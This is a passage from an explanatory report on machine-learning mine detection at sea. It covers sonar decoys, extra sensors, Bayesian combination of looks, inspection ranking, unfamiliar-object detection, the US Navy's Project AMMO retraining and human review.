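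The labels no longer conflict if engineers mark convincing decoys as "mine-like" instead of "harmless". The network can then learn to resist small alterations and still report both decoys and mines. The decoys stay on the inspection list and take half an hour each to inspect, but the labels no longer train the software to dismiss mines that resemble them.

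## Separating decoys from mines with more sensor data

When a mine and a decoy produce the same sonar image, only a different measurement can tell them apart. The decoy may look less like a mine from another angle, or its contents may differ from a mine's. An extra measurement is worth making if it takes less time than the inspections it saves and doesn't cause too many real mines to be dismissed as decoys.

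### What a second look saves

Suppose the crew in the invented example takes a 5-minute second look at each of the 214 contacts, perhaps with another sensor or from another direction, before sending the inspection vehicle. Suppose also that this keeps 95% of the mines on the list and 20% of everything else. That leaves about 9 of the 9.5 mines and 41 of the 204.5 harmless objects. The second looks take about 18 hours and the 50 remaining inspections about 25, so the total falls from 107 hours to about 43.

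| | Inspect every contact | Raise the threshold | Take a second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts to inspect | 214 | 102 | 50 |
| Hours, including second looks | 107 | 51 | 43 |
| Mines missed, on average | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Residual risk for one transit | 2.5% | 14% | 4.8% |

The expected number of missed mines rises from 0.5 to about 1, and the risk nearly doubles, to just within the 5% limit used earlier. Even so, the second look is quicker and safer than a higher threshold because it adds information about each contact.

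The second look removes 77% of the contacts, each of which would have taken 30 minutes to inspect, so it saves time if it takes less than about 23 minutes per contact. Without decoys, the same procedure would save only 7 of the 17 hours, and a commander might not accept missing more mines to save so little time.

The saving depends on the second look rejecting decoys as well as clutter. If it kept 20% of the clutter but 90% of the decoys, 176 contacts would remain and the job would take 106 hours. The crew would save one hour but miss twice as many mines.

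### Multiplying likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio of a result is the chance that a mine produces it divided by the chance that a harmless object does. When looks are independent, their ratios multiply:

odds after = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × …

Among the 214 contacts, the odds that any one is a mine are about 1 to 21.5. Passing the second look has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, which raises the odds to about 1 to 4.5, so about 18% of the contacts that pass are mines. Passing another independent look of the same quality would multiply the odds by 4.75 again, and about half of the contacts that passed it would be mines.

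Independence here means that, for a given kind of object, the result of one look doesn't help to predict the result of the next. If it does, the second ratio has to take the first result into account:

L₂ = P(z₂ | mine, z₁) / P(z₂ | harmless, z₁)

where z₁ and z₂ are the two results. The harmless objects that pass one look are likely to be those that most resemble mines. If 80% of them would also pass another look of the same kind, the ratio is only 0.95/0.80, or 1.2, and the share of mines rises from 18% to 21%. A crew that multiplied by 4.75 anyway would put it at 51%.

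Shared errors are more dangerous when the looks suggest that an object is harmless. One failed look has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.80, or 1/16. Two independent failures would give 1/256, which seems to justify dropping the contact. But a mine half covered by sediment may fail both looks for the same reason, and the second failure then adds almost no evidence.

Each extra look is also another chance to reject a mine by mistake. If a contact had to pass two independent looks to stay on the list, the crew would miss 1.4 mines on average and the risk would be 6.9%. The crew would do better to combine the results and drop a contact only when the combined evidence that it is not a mine is strong.

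### Sonar views from several angles

Another sonar pass is usually the easiest extra measurement to make, because the vehicle already carries the sonar. Park and Shin (2026), in *A Hybrid Model-Based and Model-Free Framework for Active Multi-View Viewpoint Optimization*, used software that combines views by holding a probability for each class of object, multiplying it by the network's output for each new image, and rescaling the results to add up to one.

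The method was tested on forward-looking sonar images of marine debris on a turntable, taken from eight evenly spaced viewpoints, with artificial jitter and obstructions added. Its final accuracy was 99.0%, compared with 93.4% for a planner that calculated the best next view during the search and 97.4% for one that had learned to choose views without tracking probabilities.

Park and Shin's method needed an average of only 0.34 steps to reach 90% accuracy, so the objects were apparently easy to tell apart, as a mine and a good decoy would not be. The multiplication also treats the network's errors in different views as independent, and a turntable test can't show that they would be independent on a real seabed.

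Horsley and colleagues provide some evidence on that point from their coral survey, which imaged 12,686 patches of seabed at least twice. Two looks at the same patch were typically taken from directions about 90 degrees apart. A classifier gave the same answer, coral or no coral, on both looks 87% of the time. But most patches had no coral, so much of that agreement would happen by chance. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Two independent decisions of the same accuracy would have scored 0.31.

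The same patch of seabed can look different from different directions, as with one reef patch that showed mounds from one direction and almost no features from another. The classifier's errors on different passes were therefore nearly independent, which makes several passes valuable even though a single pass is unreliable.

The result probably applies more to rocks than to decoys. A rock that casts a mine-like shadow from one side is unlikely to do so from four, but a decoy may resemble a mine from every side, so the software can make the same mistake on each pass. Extra angles should still expose decoys that resemble mines from only some directions.

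The software also has to match images of the same object. In *Automatic recognition of underwater munitions from multi-view sonar surveys*, Bryan, Haines and colleagues (2022) simulated 6,000 seabed scenes, each from three sonar positions. They trained a network to take two views and predict a third, then retrained it to classify munitions. This worked better than starting from an untrained network, though accuracy levelled off at about 80%. When they misaligned the views slightly, as navigation errors would, the predicted images became much worse.

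### Low-frequency broadband sonar

Imaging sonars mostly record an object's outer shape, but lower frequencies penetrate further into sediment and the object itself. According to *Results from the Robocademy ITN* (2019), which covers marine robotics research, the echo then includes the direct reflection, waves that have travelled around the object, and waves that have entered the shell and bounced off its inner surface. These waves reinforce or cancel one another at different frequencies, so the echo's spectrum depends partly on what is inside. Dolphins identify objects with short broadband pulses, and the Robocademy researchers used similar pulses to sort objects by filling alone.

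Low-frequency sonar could expose a decoy that is shaped like a mine but has a different interior. Most published trials concern unexploded munitions rather than sea mines. *Results from an Informal Demonstration of a Buried-UXO Detection, Classification, Geo-Location System* (Williams, Marston and colleagues, 2021) describes one held in September 2020 in Sequim Bay, Washington. Divers placed nine inert munitions at positions unknown to the sonar team, some on the seabed and some buried. They also put down crab pots, scuba tanks and cement blocks as potential false alarms.

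The team towed its sonars through the area from three directions. It had trained a neural network on similar objects at known positions nearby, and combined the network's scores with an expert's judgement. It found and correctly classified seven of the nine munitions and raised two false alarms. Both missed munitions were 81 mm mortar rounds, the smallest type in the test.

Seven out of nine is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 97%, and the test had only six planted clutter objects. Cazares and Bartel, in *Receiver-Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves to Assess Advanced Detection and Classification Technology*, explain why underwater tests are small. Permits limit how long objects may stay on the bottom, concern for divers' safety limits how many they can place and check, and waves or anchors may move objects before the sonar arrives.

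A larger blind test with the same equipment followed in September 2021. SERDP-ESTCP, the US Defense Department's environmental research programmes, reports 42 detections, with 18 of 23 munitions correctly classified (78%, the same rate as the year before). For the next round of tests, it set a target of more than 94%, with fewer than five false alarms. In the example, a second look that kept only 78% of the reported mines would raise the residual risk to about 12%.

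The US Naval Research Laboratory did better in the same bay with a low-frequency sonar on an uncrewed underwater vehicle. SERDP-ESTCP reports a combined rate of 0.95 for detection and correct classification of munitions larger than 60 mm, with two false alarms. The sonar also found munitions missing from the test range, 100 metres from where divers had put them.

In this method, as SERDP-ESTCP describes it, the vehicle crosses the area east to west, north to south and along two diagonals. Analysts later combine the echoes from all these directions into a plot of each object's spectrum against viewing angle, called its acoustic colour, and the software compares that plot with those of known munitions. The tracks are 2 to 20 metres apart, so covering a whole channel this way would take far longer than an ordinary survey.

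The University of Washington team, whose towed sonars were used in Sequim Bay, surveyed an old minesweeping training ground near the Florida Keys in spring 2025. APL-UW's *Seafloor Hazard Mitigation* reports that the team covered 9 square kilometres in 10 days and identified six buried man-made objects, including an anchor, trawling gear and cables, but found no mines. Nobody knew what was on the site beforehand, so the survey can't show how many objects the sonars missed.

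At the Florida rate, surveying the example's 10 square nautical miles would take about 38 days, compared with 25 hours for the ordinary survey. Low-frequency sonar is therefore better suited to checking contacts than to searching for them. The towed system costs about $2 million to buy, and running it in the 2021 test cost about $20,000 a day.

The echo also depends on the surroundings. SERDP-ESTCP describes a project based on the idea that the seabed and an object's position in it can change the response, so the same munition may echo differently when it is buried than when it lies on the bottom. The Sequim Bay teams' false-alarm counts are encouraging about clutter, but they are weak evidence about decoys because the teams had to reject planted objects such as a crab pot, not purpose-built decoys.

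### Magnetic and electromagnetic sensing

A steel object distorts the Earth's magnetic field around it, and a magnetometer measures the distortion. The measurement can distinguish steel from rock, even under sediment. It can't identify an explosive, and anchors and steel wreckage also produce signals.

The distortion weakens with roughly the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance leaves it about an eighth as strong. Mobility Engineering's *Autonomous Underwater Munitions and Explosives of Concern Detection System* describes a trial in which an underwater vehicle reliably detected 60 mm mortar rounds and larger munitions from 1.5 metres above the seabed. From more than 2 metres, it detected 75 mm projectiles and larger. Sea mines are much bigger, so a vehicle doesn't have to pass as close to them, but it still has to go to each contact.

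Navigation errors matter more when a magnetometer reading has to be matched to a sonar contact. The average error in the trial ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 metres, depending on the route, and was under half a metre where the vehicle passed directly over the object. On a crowded seabed, a crew could easily attribute one object's signal to its neighbour. The software also had to subtract the magnetic fields of the vehicle and its electric currents. Mines differ in how magnetic they are, so a missing signal is weak evidence that an object is safe.

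Electromagnetic induction is an active method that gives more detail. A coil sends out a magnetic field and then changes it abruptly, which creates electric currents in any metal nearby. Billings explains in *AGC in the Marine Environment* that these currents spread through the object and die away. Software compares this decay with a library of known munitions.

On land, more sensor data works well for telling munitions from clutter. In one demonstration that Cazares and Bartel describe, a team correctly classified every one of more than 70 detected munitions and wrongly kept 234 of almost 600 pieces of clutter (39%). As a second look, this has a likelihood ratio of about 2.6, meaning a munition is about 2.6 times as likely to be kept as a piece of clutter. The clutter was things like old tools and barbed wire, though, and a decoy might be kept more often.

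Underwater surveys are slower. In early 2026, a seabed crawler surveyed about eight acres of surf zone and shoreline in Maine in five days, working through a blizzard without a system failure, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Autonomous UXO Detection Demonstrated with Bayonet 350 AUGV* (2026). A contractor classified the data afterwards and gave the US Army Corps of Engineers a list of targets to investigate. At that rate, one square nautical mile would take almost a year and a half. The surf zone is a difficult place to work, but such slow coverage is a reason to use the sensor on a short list of contacts.

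In *Underwater Munitions Response Technology*, Dreyer, Jackson and colleagues (2026) list staying close to the bottom and knowing the sensor's exact position among the main difficulties. They also name "saturated response areas" as an unsolved problem. These are places with so much metal that the signals run together, as might happen where objects lie close together.

### Cameras

A camera records surface details that sonar can't, such as markings, fittings, damage and marine growth. Crews already rely on cameras to identify objects. A passing vehicle could take a quick photograph as the second look, and crews could fully inspect only the objects they can't identify from the photograph.

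Sonar and cameras usually fail for different reasons. A rock may cast a misleading acoustic shadow but look like a rock in a photograph, and murky water can ruin the photograph without affecting the sonar. For clutter, the combined likelihood ratio should therefore be close to the product of the two sensors' separate ratios. *Underwater object classification combining SAS and transferred optical-to-SAS Imagery* (2023) describes software that takes a synthetic aperture sonar image and a photograph and judges whether they show the same type of object. The combination was more accurate than existing methods.

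Sonar and the camera are less independent for decoys, because both record the outside of the object. A decoy with a convincing outline may pass for a mine on both, although a clear photograph can reveal details too fine for sonar. Ten photographs taken in the same murky water also share an error, so together they may be little more useful than one. The camera can't photograph a buried object, and Dreyer and colleagues warn of the limits of surveys that rely on sight alone.

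### Neutron sensors

A mine differs from a decoy in that it contains explosive, and a neutron sensor is the only sensor described here that tests for explosive directly. The European Union project UNCOSS (Underwater Coastal Sea Surveyor) developed one to inspect suspicious objects in harbours and coastal waters. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists three Adriatic port authorities as partners.

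The sensor's generator fires fast neutrons at the object. When the neutrons strike atomic nuclei, the nuclei give off gamma rays whose energies depend on the element. The generator also produces an alpha particle with each neutron, travelling the opposite way. The system detects the alpha particle to work out where and when the neutron set off, which lets it ignore most of the gamma rays from the surrounding water.

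*Inspection of the objects on the sea floor* (2011) reports tests on common objects that contained TNT or a harmless substitute. The researchers used gamma rays, mainly from carbon, oxygen and iron, to tell whether a shell contained explosive. The ratio of carbon to oxygen is an important clue, but it also varies with measurement conditions.

Each measurement took 10 to 30 minutes, with the sensor mounted on a remotely operated vehicle that stood on hydraulic legs. Measuring all 214 contacts would take 36 to 107 hours, excluding travel. According to *Data acquisition and analysis of the UNCOSS underwater explosive neutron sensor*, the project intended the sensor for single objects that optical and electromagnetic sensors had already located. In a field of decoys, the sensor would be most useful for the few objects that remain doubtful after a camera inspection. Measuring 10 such objects would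 take 2 to 5 hours and might save the crew from using a neutraliser on each.

The UNCOSS tests are good evidence that the physics works under water, but they don't show how often the sensor would miss explosive in a real mine. ISIS Neutron and Muon Source, a British research facility, describes later experiments that used two other neutron techniques on an explosive substitute. Both are much less sensitive to background gamma radiation. The facility suggests that underwater drones with compact neutron sources could one day use these techniques in the Baltic Sea.

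### Comparison with an earlier survey

Crews can detect changes since an earlier survey in two ways. The simpler way is to compare the old and new lists of contacts and keep the new contacts that have no earlier match. The more sensitive way is to align the old and new sonar images and subtract one from the other. Midtgaard's *Automated change detection in streaming SAS imagery* reports that a new object keeps its usual highlight and shadow in the difference image, while a removed object appears with light and dark reversed.

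The interval between surveys can be long. In *Challenges of automated change detection in repeat-pass synthetic aperture sonar imagery*, Midtgaard, Sæbø and Warakagoda compared images of a muddy seabed in Norway taken two days and ten years apart. After ten years, the fine texture was unrecognisable, but a wreck and debris were still in place and the software could align the images. One large piece of debris had turned, so it appeared as a change. In images of a seagrass meadow off Elba taken a year apart, the same method revealed that a car wheel had been removed.

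A more sensitive version of the method compares the phase of the echoes as well as their strength. Midtgaard and colleagues cite research suggesting that on shallow sand it may work for only about a day, because tiny movements of sediment spoil the match. *Results and Analysis of Coherent Change Detection Experiments* describes trials at two sites, with surveys two to eight days apart. Most peacetime surveys will be much too old to use with this method.

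In *Interoperable Image-Based Change Detection* (2023), Klemm, Groen and Schmaljohann tested comparison by strength alone on 3,661 pairs of images. They counted a comparison as a success if it produced no more detections than the single image, which is a lenient standard. About half succeeded. The rate rose to 80.1% when the two tracks ran within about 7 metres of each other, on nearly the same course and at similar heights. Surveyors had not collected the images for this purpose, so a planned repeat survey should do better. The researchers also successfully compared images from different sonars and, in one case, images taken about three and a half years apart.

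Comparing a neural network's internal descriptions of the seabed seems much less promising than comparing the images themselves. When Horsley and colleagues searched by similarity for the other view of a patch, it was among the ten closest matches only 0.32% of the time.

When comparison works, it can also reveal mines of an unfamiliar type, because the software doesn't need information about what they look like. Midtgaard and colleagues suggest that comparison may be the only feasible way to find some of these mines.

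Comparing a new survey with an earlier one removes only the clutter that was already there. If someone laid the mines and decoys after the earlier survey, P(new | mine) and P(new | decoy) are both close to 1, so the likelihood ratio is about 1, however accurately the software aligns the images. Fishing gear and litter that arrive between surveys also appear as new.

Suppose that, in the example, this comparison removes 90% of the reported clutter and no mines. Without decoys, it cuts the list from 34 contacts to 12 and inspection time from 17 hours to 6. With decoys, the list falls from 214 contacts to 192, and the inspections still take 96 hours.

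## Choosing which contacts to inspect and updating the software

A crew with 214 contacts and too little time to inspect them all has to decide which to inspect first. It can improve on the order of the software's list by also considering where each contact lies and how long it takes to reach. Over time, engineers can use the inspection results to update the software.

### From scores to probabilities

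To compare contacts, the crew needs the probability that each is a mine, but the software's score may not equal that probability. Scores are calibrated if about 30% of the contacts that score 0.3 turn out to be mines, and the same holds for every other score. Engineers can calibrate the software by running it on labelled images, grouping the contacts it finds by score, and replacing each score with the share of mines in its group.

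Decoys make the calibration inaccurate because they change the mixture of objects. In the invented example, the average chance that a contact is a mine is 28% without decoys and 4.4% with them. Software calibrated on the original mixture would keep reporting an average of about 28%.

The crew can discover the error from its own inspections. If 28% of contacts were mines, 20 randomly chosen inspections would turn up at most one mine only about 1% of the time. That would happen 78% of the time if 4.4% were mines. Ten hours of inspections can provide strong evidence that the old probabilities no longer apply. The crew can then divide every contact's odds of being a mine by about eight. The sample has to be random, because the highest-scoring contacts aren't typical of the list. If the decoys are concentrated in one part of the channel, each part needs its own correction.

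### Ranking by risk removed per hour

When the risks are small, the residual risk from the contacts on the list is roughly the sum of q·p over those that nobody has inspected. Here q is the chance that a contact is a mine and p is the chance that a passing ship would set it off. Inspecting a contact, and neutralising it if it is a mine, removes its share of the sum. If the inspection takes t hours, including travel, the reduction in risk per hour is

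q·p / t

Three invented contacts show how this can change the order.

| Contact | Chance it is a mine (q) | Chance a ship sets it off (p) | Hours (t) | Risk removed per hour (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the channel | 30% | 1% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Mid-channel, nearby | 10% | 10% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Mid-channel, farther away | 10% | 10% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The contact most likely to be a mine comes last, because few ships would pass close enough to set it off.

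Ranking contacts by position helps even when the software can't distinguish mines from decoys at all. Suppose half the contacts lie near the ships' track, where p is 9%, half lie farther out, where p is 1%, and the crew has time for 70 inspections. The residual risk is about 30% if the crew picks from all the contacts at random, but about 20% if it inspects only those near the track.

The travel time in t depends on where the vehicle is, so the crew has to recalculate the ranking as the vehicle moves. Following the ranking strictly could also send the vehicle back and forth across the channel, so a planner would normally group neighbouring contacts into one trip.

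### Routing ships through water with fewer contacts

If ships can keep to a narrow lane, the crew can leave most contacts uninspected. Suppose the example's area is a channel 1 nautical mile wide and 10 long, and ships need a lane 0.2 nautical miles wide. An average straight lane contains 43 of the contacts, and inspecting those would take about 21 hours, compared with 107 for all 214.

A survey of the whole channel lets planners choose a lane with fewer contacts than average. If the contacts are scattered at random, the emptiest of five straight lanes side by side will contain about 35. A lane that could shift to the emptiest fifth of the channel at every mile would contain about 21. Large ships can't turn that sharply, so a practical route would contain a number somewhere between the two. The 25-hour survey and the inspections would together fit within the 60-hour deadline used earlier,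 with some time left for the margins on each side of the lane.

Planners can find such a route by dividing the map into squares, giving each square a penalty, and running a standard shortest-path program to find the route with the lowest total penalty. The penalty shouldn't depend only on the number of contacts, since a square with few contacts may be empty or may be one where the sonar performed badly. Guerneve and colleagues' map of estimated detection probability would help, because planners could use it to add a penalty for mines that the software may have missed.

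### When another look is worthwhile

A second look with sonar is useful only if its result could change what the crew does next. In the earlier example, passing the second look multiplied a contact's odds of being a mine by 4.75, and failing divided them by 16. Suppose the crew leaves a contact alone once its chance of being a mine is below 1%.

A contact that starts at 4.4% rises to 18% if it passes the second look and falls to 0.3% if it fails, so the result decides whether the crew inspects it. A contact that starts at 30% would still be at 2.6% after failing, so the crew would inspect it either way and should skip the second look. A contact that starts at 0.1% would reach only 0.5% after passing, so the crew would leave it either way. With these numbers, a second look can change the decision only for contacts that start between about 0.2% and 14%.

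This calculation covers only one more look. Planning several looks in a row is harder because the best direction for each look depends on what the previous one showed.

### Planning a sequence of sonar views

Researchers often describe that problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing actions when the true state is hidden. For a sonar contact, the hidden state is the kind of object it is. The possible actions are to view it from another direction or to stop and classify it. Each view takes time, and a wrong classification carries a penalty.

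The planning program keeps a belief b, which is a probability for each kind of object x. After the vehicle takes view a and obtains image z, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(x) = O(z | x, a)·b(x) / Σ O(z | y, a)·b(y)

O is the chance of obtaining that image from that kind of object in that view, and the sum runs over every kind y. The value of a belief is then

V(b) = max { S(b), max over a of [ −c(a) + average of V(b′) ] }

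S(b) is the expected reward for classifying the object now, and c(a) is the penalty for taking view a. The vehicle stops inspecting the object when S(b) is at least the value of the best further view.

In *Adaptive multiview target classification in synthetic aperture sonar images*, Myers and Williams (2012) applied this model to sonar images from NATO experiments at sea. They estimated O from how closely an image resembled a set of templates prepared in advance. Choosing each view based on the earlier ones gave more accurate classifications than using a fixed set of views. However, *Learning Which Side to Scan* points out that the reward in a 2010 version of their work did not include the cost of extra views, so taking longer would not have reduced a program's reward.

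Hollinger, Mitra and Sukhatme (2011) also found that planning the views could cut the number needed for underwater inspection by up to 80%, compared with methods that didn't choose their views. In *Reactive Data Gathering for Underwater Mine Countermeasures*, Barr, Williams and Nicholson (2011) separated mines from harmless objects by updating the probabilities after each look, using a table of how often the recognition software confused the two. A table compiled from ordinary clutter would understate how often the software mistakes a decoy for a mine.

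Cornell University and two US Navy centres developed informative multi-view planning, a method that chooses which views to take and an efficient path between them. One reason for it is limited battery life, according to ECO Magazine's *Cornell and US Navy Raise Bar for Autonomous Underwater Imaging*. *Learning Which Side to Scan*, by researchers from the University of Michigan and the US Naval Research Laboratory, compares this method with a newer one in which a neural network learns by trial and error which view to take next and when to stop. In each simulated survey, a vehicle searched a square 1.2 kilometres on a side for 16 objects: cylinders, cones, blocks, pyramids and rocks.

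| Method | Average views per object | Accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey pass only | 1 | 62.8% | 3.9 |
| All six views, scores averaged | 6 | 91.9% | 7.4 |
| Informative multi-view planning | 3.6 | 90.9% | 6.0 |
| Learned choice of views | 1.2 | 95.2% | 4.9 |

The learned method added about 4 minutes per object to the basic survey, compared with 13 minutes for taking all six views. For 214 contacts, the added time would be about 13 hours instead of 47.

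Stopping early lowered accuracy by about four percentage points, since the researchers' own classifier reached 99% when given all six views. The table doesn't show this loss because the methods in it used different classifiers. The reward also penalized every mistake equally. For mine clearance, the penalty should be much larger for dismissing a mine than for inspecting a rock, and a program trained that way would probably take more views before dismissing a contact.

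Learning the policy in advance also makes decisions faster. Park and Shin trained their program with a reward for reducing uncertainty and penalties for distance travelled and for each extra view. It chose a view in 0.6 milliseconds, while a planner that searched possible sequences during the mission took 70 milliseconds. Both times are negligible compared with the minutes a vehicle needs to reach its next viewpoint, so the better accuracy matters more than the speed.

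None of these experiments included objects designed to be mistaken for one another. If a decoy looks like a mine from every direction, extra views can't separate the two. A program with a separate class for decoys would account for this and send the contact straight to inspection, while one without that class would assign a higher probability to the decoy being a mine as it collected more views.

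### Detecting unfamiliar objects

Recognition software can also be given an object unlike anything in its training data, such as a new type of mine. A typical classifier with several classes divides a total probability of one among them, so it cannot label an object "none of these". It may give a new mine a high score for "rock" because the other classes fit even worse. Kitware (2024), a US software company, warns that thresholds on class scores can be unreliable for spotting novel objects, and that most methods either assign these objects to a known class or miss them.

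One remedy is to measure how much of the input has no effect on the network's output. Suppose one layer of a network adds two numbers. The inputs (3, 3) and (6, 0) both give 6, so later layers can't distinguish them. The difference between them, (3, −3), lies in the layer's null space, the set of changes to an input that leave the layer's output the same. The input (3, 3) has no component in the null space, but (6, 0) has one that is 71% as long as the whole input. If the two numbers were nearly equal in all the training data, that large component would mark (6, 0) as unfamiliar, even though its output looks normal.

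Cook (2025), in *Competency Awareness Using Null Space Projections*, developed this idea into a method that controls the size of the ignored part throughout a network and uses it to score unfamiliarity. The same network still does the classifying, so a vehicle wouldn't need a second one. Cook, Khoury and colleagues (2023), in *Null Space Analysis for Detecting Unknown Objects During Automatic Target Recognition Tasks*, applied it to sonar contacts that were neither expected targets nor known false alarms, so that the software could flag them for additional review. It detected these contacts better than similar methods, two of which Aubard and colleagues name as SSD and ReAct.

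For passive sonar, *Toward Low-Resource Hydroacoustic Signature-Based Ship Detection With Out-of-Domain Detection Capability* (2026) reports an area under the ROC curve of about 93% for recognising unfamiliar ship sounds. At that level, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of familiar sounds would catch only about two-thirds of unfamiliar ones, if the scores for the two groups followed bell curves of equal width.

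Performance may also depend heavily on which unfamiliar objects the researchers chose. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024), a study of radar images, found that good results with one set of unknown targets don't guarantee good results with another. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that the usual measures cannot show that a detector ignored an unknown object altogether. Such an object never becomes a contact, so it gets no unfamiliarity score.

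A more general detector could reduce that problem. In *Expect the unexpected*, Guerneve and Mignotte propose software that looks for man-made objects of any kind, because vehicles will meet objects and seabeds that were not in the training data. *Deep Neural Networks for Marine Debris Detection in Sonar Images* (2019) provides some earlier evidence that this can work. A detector trained on other objects gave high scores to a chain, a large tyre and a wrench, although the tests had no labelled positions from which to calculate a detection rate.

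An unfamiliar object should be inspected even if its mine score is low, because the score comes from comparing it with known mines and known clutter, and it resembles neither. Software can follow this rule by dropping an object only when its mine score is low and it looks familiar.

In the example with decoys, the software rejects about 486 objects. Flagging 5% of them as unfamiliar would add about 24 inspections, or 12 hours. If one of the ten mines is a new type that the software always rejects, the residual risk is about 7%. An unfamiliarity check that catches two-thirds of such mines would lower it to about 4%. The check would help little with convincing decoys, because they resemble known mines.

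### Project AMMO

Once the crew has identified a new type of mine, engineers can teach the software to recognise it. Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) is the US Navy's programme for doing this quickly. It began in 2022 with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces. Domino, the project's lead software company, wrote in *Mean time to effect* (2026) that the Navy could previously update the recognition software only when a vehicle came in for hardware maintenance. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the Navy could now send new models to a vehicle remotely when it surfaced.

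Domino's platform connects several companies' tools for training models, installing them on vehicles and monitoring them in use. Stone reports that the system combines side-scan sonar with camera images and lets the Navy identify failures and send out corrections. Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%* describes monitoring software that compares new sensor data with the training data, alerts engineers to inconsistencies, and displays images in clusters so that engineers can find the kinds the model gets wrong. Such monitoring can reveal that the seabed or the objects on it have changed, but engineers still need objects of confirmed identity to learn whether the model is missing mines as a result.

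Domino says that the project cut retraining from 12 months to 6 days and deployment to vehicles from 6 months to 6 days. Fiddler AI's 97% figure is probably the same deployment result, since a cut from 6 months to 6 days is about 97%. A Marine Corps officer who led the project also told Bloomberg that deployment had fallen from six months to less than a week, which supports Domino's deployment figure. The retraining figure comes only from the company.

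In an exercise in autumn 2023, Navy staff collected sensor data, trained new models for a wider range of threats and sent them back to the operators, according to an officer quoted in a case study by Domino. The company received $16.5 million in 2025 to continue the work, and Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* reported that it was expanding beyond mines. In late April 2026, while the Navy was clearing the Strait of Hormuz, it awarded Domino another contract worth up to $99.7 million. Domino's chief operating officer told Reuters that vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in a week instead of a year.

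These figures measure speed, but they don't show how many more mines the updated models found or whether any model became worse at finding older types. Even six days is slightly longer than the 132 hours that the whole clearance takes in the example with decoys, so retraining would mainly help with the next area. It could also help with the current one if engineers ran the new model on the sonar images already collected. At five seconds per image, an ordinary processor would get through the survey's 1,500 images in about two hours, and the new model might find mines that the old one had rejected.

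### Safeguards for fast retraining

When engineers can release new models quickly, a mistake can also reach every vehicle quickly. As in the earlier examples of retraining on decoys and of data poisoning, a model can learn to dismiss real mines while its overall scores improve. Engineers therefore need to control what goes into the training data and test whether the new model misses mines that the previous one detected.

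Fast retraining makes it harder to enforce the rule that only identified objects receive training labels, because the engineers may want new data before the crew has finished its inspections.

Engineers also need enough test images of each mine type, none of them used for training. If a model detects the mine in all of 59 independent test images of one type, they can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such mines under similar conditions. A model that missed exactly 5% would detect all 59 only about 5% of the time, since 0.95^59 ≈ 0.05. Fifty-nine images of one object from almost the same position wouldn't count as independent. Engineers may not have enough images of a newly discovered mine type, in which case the model's detection rate for it will remain uncertain after the update.

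Before release, engineers should run the old and new models on the same held-out images and examine every mine that only the old model found. Suppose the old model finds 190 of 200 mines and the new one finds 192. The new model may have found eight mines that the old one missed, and missed six that the old one found. If all six belong to a type with ten images in the test, the new model finds at most four of the ten, and it isn't safe to release on its own.

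Until they fix the problem, the engineers can run both models and report any object that either one classifies as mine-like, which keeps the old detections and adds the new ones. This produces more false alarms to inspect, but that is usually better than missing a type of mine the old model could detect. Keeping the old model installed also lets the crew switch back to it immediately if the new one fails at sea.

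### Human review and full automation

If the software is good enough, a navy could let it, rather than an analyst, decide which contacts to inspect. The best evidence for this comes from *On the Use of Tiny Convolutional Neural Networks for Human-Expert-Level Classification Performance* (2021), in which very small networks matched and sometimes surpassed a human expert at classifying synthetic aperture sonar images. The images came from real surveys in varied environments, so the result holds outside the laboratory.

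Other comparisons favour keeping an analyst. *Binary classification of mine-like-objects within side scan sonar images* (Chacko and Grabert, 2024) compared a neural network with an experienced operator on the same side-scan images. The network took a fraction of a second per image but raised more false alarms. Steiniger, of the German Aerospace Center, tested detectors that all produced many false alarms, including one that found up to 99.5% of targets. Comparing software with one person reveals little about analysts in general, since Barrett's participants differed so widely.

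Navies have mostly used the software to reduce analysts' work. SeeByte has supplied its product to six navies, including those of the United States and Britain, and its *ATR System* describes the product as an "assist tool" for analysis after a mission. In the US project, the models did most of the image sorting, but sailors still reviewed the images sent to them. A defence official told Bloomberg that the time needed to search the seabed had halved, and that missions used ten fewer sailors and were two days shorter. These figures are good evidence that the software saved labour, but they don't show whether the remaining sailors caught its mistakes.

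Full automation is easiest to justify for adding contacts to the inspection list, because a mistake wastes about half an hour. Dismissing objects is riskier, but the software has to do some of it. In the example, an analyst would need 81 hours to study the 486 objects the software rejects at 10 minutes each. A quick look at 30 seconds each would take four hours, but only about one in 1,000 such objects is a mine, and people often miss targets that rare.

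The analyst can do more good by reviewing the inspection order. An analyst who knows where ships will pass, where an old wreck lies or what is in intelligence reports about the minefield can use this information, which isn't in the sonar image, to move contacts up the list. The software can recalculate the ranking after every inspection, which would be tedious for a person with 214 contacts.

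## Results from official tests and the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Experiments on stored images can't show how a whole minehunting system performs at sea, with a crew, breakdowns and an unfamiliar seabed. The Pentagon's tests and the 2026 clearance of the Strait of Hormuz come closer to real conditions, but neither has produced a public measurement of how decoys affect mine clearance.

### The 2019 Knifefish test

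The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) judges whether new equipment works when military crews use it. In May 2019, Navy operators tested Knifefish, an uncrewed underwater vehicle that searches for moored, bottom and buried mines, near the entrance to Boston harbour. They ran six missions in each of two areas where the Navy had placed stand-ins for foreign mines. After each mission, they recovered the vehicle, and machine-learning software processed its data.

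DOT&E concluded that Knifefish needed further development. The test areas resembled the ones the developers had used to train and tune the classification software, so DOT&E could not assess how well the software would work in new areas, where the networks in the three-site study did worst. The test also included only a few types of mine, and the developers had already worked with all of them.

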